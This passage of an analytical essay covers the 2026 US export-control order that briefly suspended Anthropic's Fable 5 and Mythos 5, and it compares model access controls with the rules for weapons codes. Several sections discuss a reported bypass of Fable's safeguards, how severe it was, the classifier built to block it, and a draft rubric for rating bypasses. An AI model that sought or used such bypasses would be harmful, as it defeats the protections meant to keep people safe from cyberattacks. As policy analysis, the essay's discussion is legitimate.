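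Officials restrict weapons codes because of what an outsider could learn from them, while the fear behind withholding these models, according to Mills's sources, is that nobody can control them. Restricting access to a small group of trustworthy users does little to solve that problem. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Several employees also feared that executives would put profits first. After the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. By then investors had valued the company at around $2 trillion, a price that presumably depends on selling much more in future. The promise will be hardest to keep if Anthropic cannot sell its best model.

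### Company vetting and government clearance

Suppose a bank wants 200 of its security analysts to use a restricted model. Under a scheme like Project Glasswing, the developer approves the bank, and the bank can choose which analysts log in. If the bank wanted them to see Restricted Data, the government would have to investigate each of the 200, checking things like criminal records, debts and foreign contacts. Each analyst would also need an official reason to see the data, and most who were not US citizens would probably be ineligible.

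Companies vet users much faster than governments do, as the growth of Project Glasswing within a few months shows, and they can include foreign organisations that need to repair the same software. Government investigators can learn more about a person because they have access to police and intelligence records that a company cannot see. A cleared person who leaks Restricted Data may go to prison, whereas a company can usually only close a customer's account and sue, unless the customer has also broken another law.

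A company that offers hosted access has one advantage after it lets someone in, because it can see what users ask and cut them off immediately. A clearance is mainly a judgement about whether a person will behave well, and it did not stop Lee from copying the codes. But the computers he used also recorded the copying, and a developer's records will be no more useful than those were unless someone reads them.

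The company also has a conflict of interest, since the organisations it vets are its customers. Five of them provide a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so refusing one would be expensive. Anthropic might also be tempted to exclude a competitor that had a good use for the model. Its legal form gives it some protection against shareholder pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose, and a separate trust will generally choose most of its directors. Neither arrangement gives a rejected applicant a right of appeal, whereas a person denied a clearance can usually contest the decision.

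## The US order of June 2026 against two models already on sale

In June 2026 the US government, rather than the company selling them, briefly decided who could use two commercial AI models. It issued an export control order because officials were worried about hacking. They did not classify the weights, and nobody claimed that the models held nuclear secrets. The order is still the closest anyone has come to trying weapons-code access rules on a commercial model, because officials decided who could use the models and excluded even some of the developer's own engineers.

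### Eighteen days under export control

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Within three days, researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the Treasury secretary, and that government officials then scrambled for 24 hours.

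At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or providing it to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign employees at its US offices. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for every customer. Its other models stayed on sale.

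The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign persons. Suppose a hospital in Ohio employs three programmers: an American citizen, a Brazilian with permanent residence, and an Indian citizen on a temporary work visa. Export law counts only the Indian programmer as a foreign person, so the other two could lawfully have gone on using Fable. But all three log in from the same building, perhaps through the same company account.

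Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter about Mythos. He had decided that "certain trusted partners" could have the model (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The organisations on an attached list no longer needed a licence, and the exemption extended to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's. It covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

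The second letter did not restore access to Fable, so for four days an approved group could use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos returned first to a set of US organisations, and that the company was still working with the government to restore it to the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

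### Two accounts of the same bypass

Officials described the bypass as grave and Anthropic as uncooperative. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass and that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Rozenshtein relays Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls after the company refused. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that the controls had followed within two hours of the refusal.

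Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. By 30 June the company had reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and it said that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had not mentioned this code in its first statement. It now said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

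If that comparison is right, it is strong evidence against the description of a cyber weapon, because an attacker would have little reason to break through Fable's safeguards for something a much weaker model can do. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report. A bypass that gave modest results there might give more dangerous ones to somebody who kept trying. Anthropic responds that the technique gave access to one borderline behaviour and to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

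Outsiders can't settle the matter because the government left no public written record of its findings. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be awkward for the department, but the public has only Anthropic's word for it. Amazon's position doesn't help much either, because Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, and so had reasons both to protect the company and to damage it.

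Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that a federal judge struck down one version of that label in August on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another in September. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity was also behind the June order, but he does not base his criticism on that suspicion. He argues that the order needed a proper procedure even if the technical case for it was sound.

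To address the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also notes. Fable's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably innocent, because Anthropic had given them a wide safety margin. It regarded the bypass as a small intrusion into that margin.

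The two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their draft would score a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could learn it. It would serve some of the same purposes as classification guides for weapons information. The first criterion matches Anthropic's main argument from June, since a bypass scores low if weaker models can already do the same thing. An official who worries about the total number of capable tools in circulation might weigh that criterion differently.

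### The provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

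The second ground fits the order poorly. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to serve any foreign person, whether a dentist in Canada or an intelligence officer in China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter identified no particular military-intelligence use. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for restricting every foreign person on that basis, regardless of country.

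The Biden administration's short-lived rule of January 2025 gave the weights of closed models their own entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, on the Commerce Department's control list. Harvard Law Review treats that entry as gone, whereas Mayer Brown and Reddie say the department has chosen not to enforce the rule. Lutnick did not invoke it in either case. According to Dunya News' *Regulatory action on chips, AI is coming, Commerce official says*, the head of the department's export control bureau told Congress in July that the administration would not bring back the Biden rule.

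ECCN 4E091 would not have done what Lutnick wanted anyway. Export law was written for things that move. If Anthropic sent its weights to a laboratory in Paris, a file would leave the country, but when someone in Paris types a question into Fable, the weights stay on machines Anthropic controls and only an answer crosses the border. Rozenshtein explains that a control on weights is the cleanest use of export law, but it would affect the foreign engineers at Anthropic who handle the file, not ordinary customers.

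The Commerce Department had itself found that letting someone abroad use software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the department's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, but it had not become law by the time of the order. Congress would have little need for the bill if the department already had this power.

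### The comparison with object code

Foreign users inside the United States raise a separate legal problem, because nothing crosses a border when they use a model hosted there. The government has to rely on the deemed export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review argues that using Fable is not a release. When the Commerce Department revised its rules in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Fable's customers never see its weights, architecture or source code.

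The essay then draws a comparison with ordinary software. The rule on deemed exports applies to source code and explicitly excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. An American company can therefore give a foreign employee in California the finished program, even though an engineer might recover much of the source code from it. Such reverse engineering is slow and inefficient, and the rule does not treat the mere possibility of it as a release of the source code.

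A customer could likewise try to recover some of Fable's abilities by distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, there is no reason to treat that possibility more strictly than the reverse engineering of a program. If anything, the customer starts with less than the foreign employee, who has a complete working copy of the program.

According to the essay, the government would probably answer that distillation makes access to a frontier model equivalent to release. It could quote Anthropic, which has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models by querying them systematically. This answer has some force, because Anthropic says foreign developers have already been distilling its models, whereas the object-code rule concerns something an engineer might do one day. But the argument is strongest for customers who ask questions in bulk, and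 the order also covered a foreign nurse who asked three questions. Even successful distillation gives a rival an ability of the model without the file of weights.

The object-code argument applies only inside the United States, because the exclusion concerns deemed exports and a company that sends object code abroad is still exporting software. For customers overseas, Anthropic would have had to rely on the older opinions on remote access. The argument might also have a consequence its proponents don't want. Lawyers who discuss free speech already liken weights to object code, since only a machine can use them. If the export rules treated weights the same way, a company might be free to give the whole file to a foreign employee in California, and the government would lose the best-fitting part of its case. Harvard Law Review avoids this result by treating direct access to weights as probably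 a release of technology, and Rozenshtein also calls the weights a technology item. No court has decided the point.

The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled, so an answer that helped someone build such software might qualify. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. It would also avoid the difficulty about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name and did not mention particular answers or the items they might help to develop. Harvard Law Review adds that an answer nobody has requested yet is at most something a user could obtain.

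The president's emergency economic powers were another possible legal basis. Sanctions on Russia under those powers already restrict some cloud services. But the statute exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may well count as such. Harvard Law Review describes this as a weaker basis than the export rules.

Some lawyers think the order was reasonable despite these difficulties. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls the government's case persuasive. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and on this view a cautious official stops the transfer first and settles the technical argument afterwards, since nobody can take the transfer back. The theft or publication of weights is so alarming for the same reason. The argument is less convincing for hosted access, because Anthropic could have cut off a dangerous customer at any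 time. The government could not have recalled any harmful answers already given, but the two sides disagreed about whether there were any.

### Kessler's testimony and the lawsuit that ended early

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether his bureau had analysed those risks, he said the work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI.

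Kessler also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally help review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal agreement. The Department of Energy, which decides who may see weapons codes, therefore had no formal part in the closest attempt to control a commercial model as those codes are controlled.

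Members of both parties complained about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making policy in private letters to individual companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether the bureau needed better policies more than money for enforcement. Kessler expected further rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation meant more security. He told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the voluntary review that President Trump had ordered on 2 June. Michael broadened the threat in October, when he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line and cited the old limits on encryption as a precedent.

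Rasser wants Congress to replace this with a review agency and graded remedies. After a report like Amazon's, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order, with written findings due within 30 days. A narrow bypass might lead only to a repair and closer monitoring. He thinks this speed is possible because CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and could check a specific claim against what it knows about the model. But CAISI had only about 30 staff, so the plan would need much more funding as well as a new law.

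The only known legal challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", and that a step this important needed clear authorisation from Congress. It also said that losing Fable was making its business less viable.

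Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, and Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers dated 31 July, refers to the dismissal, so no court ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export. The born-secret doctrine has a similar history, since the government abandoned the *Progressive* case before an appeals court could rule. A short order may end before a judge can consider it, leaving officials free to rely on the same theory again.

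The government has since used a more conventional method for chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms and other restricted organisations from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). The rule covers the use of hardware, so it leaves open whether a question to Claude is an export. But it shows that the department can write a public rule about remote access aimed at particular users. In June, Mayer Brown suggested something similar for models, a temporary listing that would show every developer which technical features concerned the government.

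### The four differences in practice

Officials restricted Fable and Mythos based on what Fable had written, much as a classification officer could act on one secret answer. Nobody could inspect the weights for dangerous knowledge. This did not delay the officials, but it made it harder to judge how serious the problem was. Two reviewers who disagree about a weapons file can look up the same line in the same classification guide, whereas in June each side had a handful of outputs and its own view of what they implied about what else the model might do.

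The government had in effect cleared the service for sale, but not the weights themselves. No one had to remove knowledge from the weights before the models came back. The remedy Anthropic described was a classifier, which is separate from the weights. As far as the company has disclosed, a thief who stole the weights on 1 July would have got the same abilities as one who stole them on 12 June.

The critics have a stronger case about mixed abilities. The complaint against Fable concerned hacking, but the order applied to the whole model, so it also took Fable away from people who used it to draft contracts or translate letters. The new classifier separated harmful requests from harmless ones more precisely, though it still blocked some harmless programming. On 26 June the government sorted the users instead, as is done with weapons codes. It let an approved group use Mythos with few safeguards,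 without asking anyone to separate the dangerous abilities from the rest. This worked for those organisations but did nothing for the general public.

Private ownership did little to stop the government from restricting the models. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied the same evening, although the government had neither paid for the models nor supplied any secrets to them. A company preparing to sell shares may have reason to avoid a long fight with Washington. The order was more disruptive than it would have been at a weapons laboratory, which hires people who can get clearances. Anthropic had recruited researchers from many countries, and the order barred them from the company's own product overnight. Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department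 and White House official, as saying that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the rules on deemed exports because of the rules' effect on American business.

The order also did not bind foreign developers. If Anthropic's tests are correct, Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. Its developer, Moonshot, would not have had to obey a letter from Lutnick.

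The order was far more disruptive than a comparable restriction on a weapons code would be, because so many people used the models. Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. If Los Alamos barred a group of people from a weapons code for 18 days, hardly anyone outside the weapons programme would notice. The damage gave both sides a reason to settle quickly, and Rozenshtein thought the government also feared that a long ban would weaken confidence in the American AI industry.

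The restriction may have ended because the models were too widely used to restrict, or because Anthropic had built the classifier that the government wanted. The public record does not show which reason counted for more.

### Checking nationality in advance

Supporters of access controls can fairly reply that the letter behind the worldwide shutdown did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. If Anthropic had already checked its customers' identities, it could have kept serving citizens and permanent residents that Friday evening, and the order would have looked much less like an attempt to ban a product. On this view, the shutdown shows how Anthropic had designed its accounts but little about AI models in general. Reddie remarks that turning off the models for everyone may have served a political purpose.

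Other companies seem likely to prepare for similar orders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A developer could ask individuals for a passport or proof of residence when they open an account. A business customer could certify which of its staff qualify and give each a separate login. Banks already do much more than this before opening an account.

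The checks would be hardest where the developer doesn't know the user. Many companies build Claude into their own products and pass their customers' questions on to it, so they would have to check their customers too. Some people would refuse to show a passport to use a chatbot, and others would borrow an account from someone who had shown one. Checking Mythos users should have been easier, because Anthropic had chosen the partner organisations itself, but it would still have needed to know the nationality of every employee who logged in.

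With perfect identity checks, Anthropic could have kept Fable available only to Americans and permanent residents. All customers abroad, and foreign employees in the United States, including Anthropic's own, would still have lost access until the company obtained licences. The lack of such checks therefore explains only part of the disruption. The rest affected people whom a weapons laboratory would never have served.

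Nationality was also a poor guide to risk. Under the June order, an unvetted American could lawfully use Fable, while a French engineer who had spent years building its safeguards could not. Under the rules for weapons codes, both would have needed a clearance. On 26 June, Lutnick stopped applying the nationality restriction to the trusted partners, giving their foreign employees access and relying on their employers instead.
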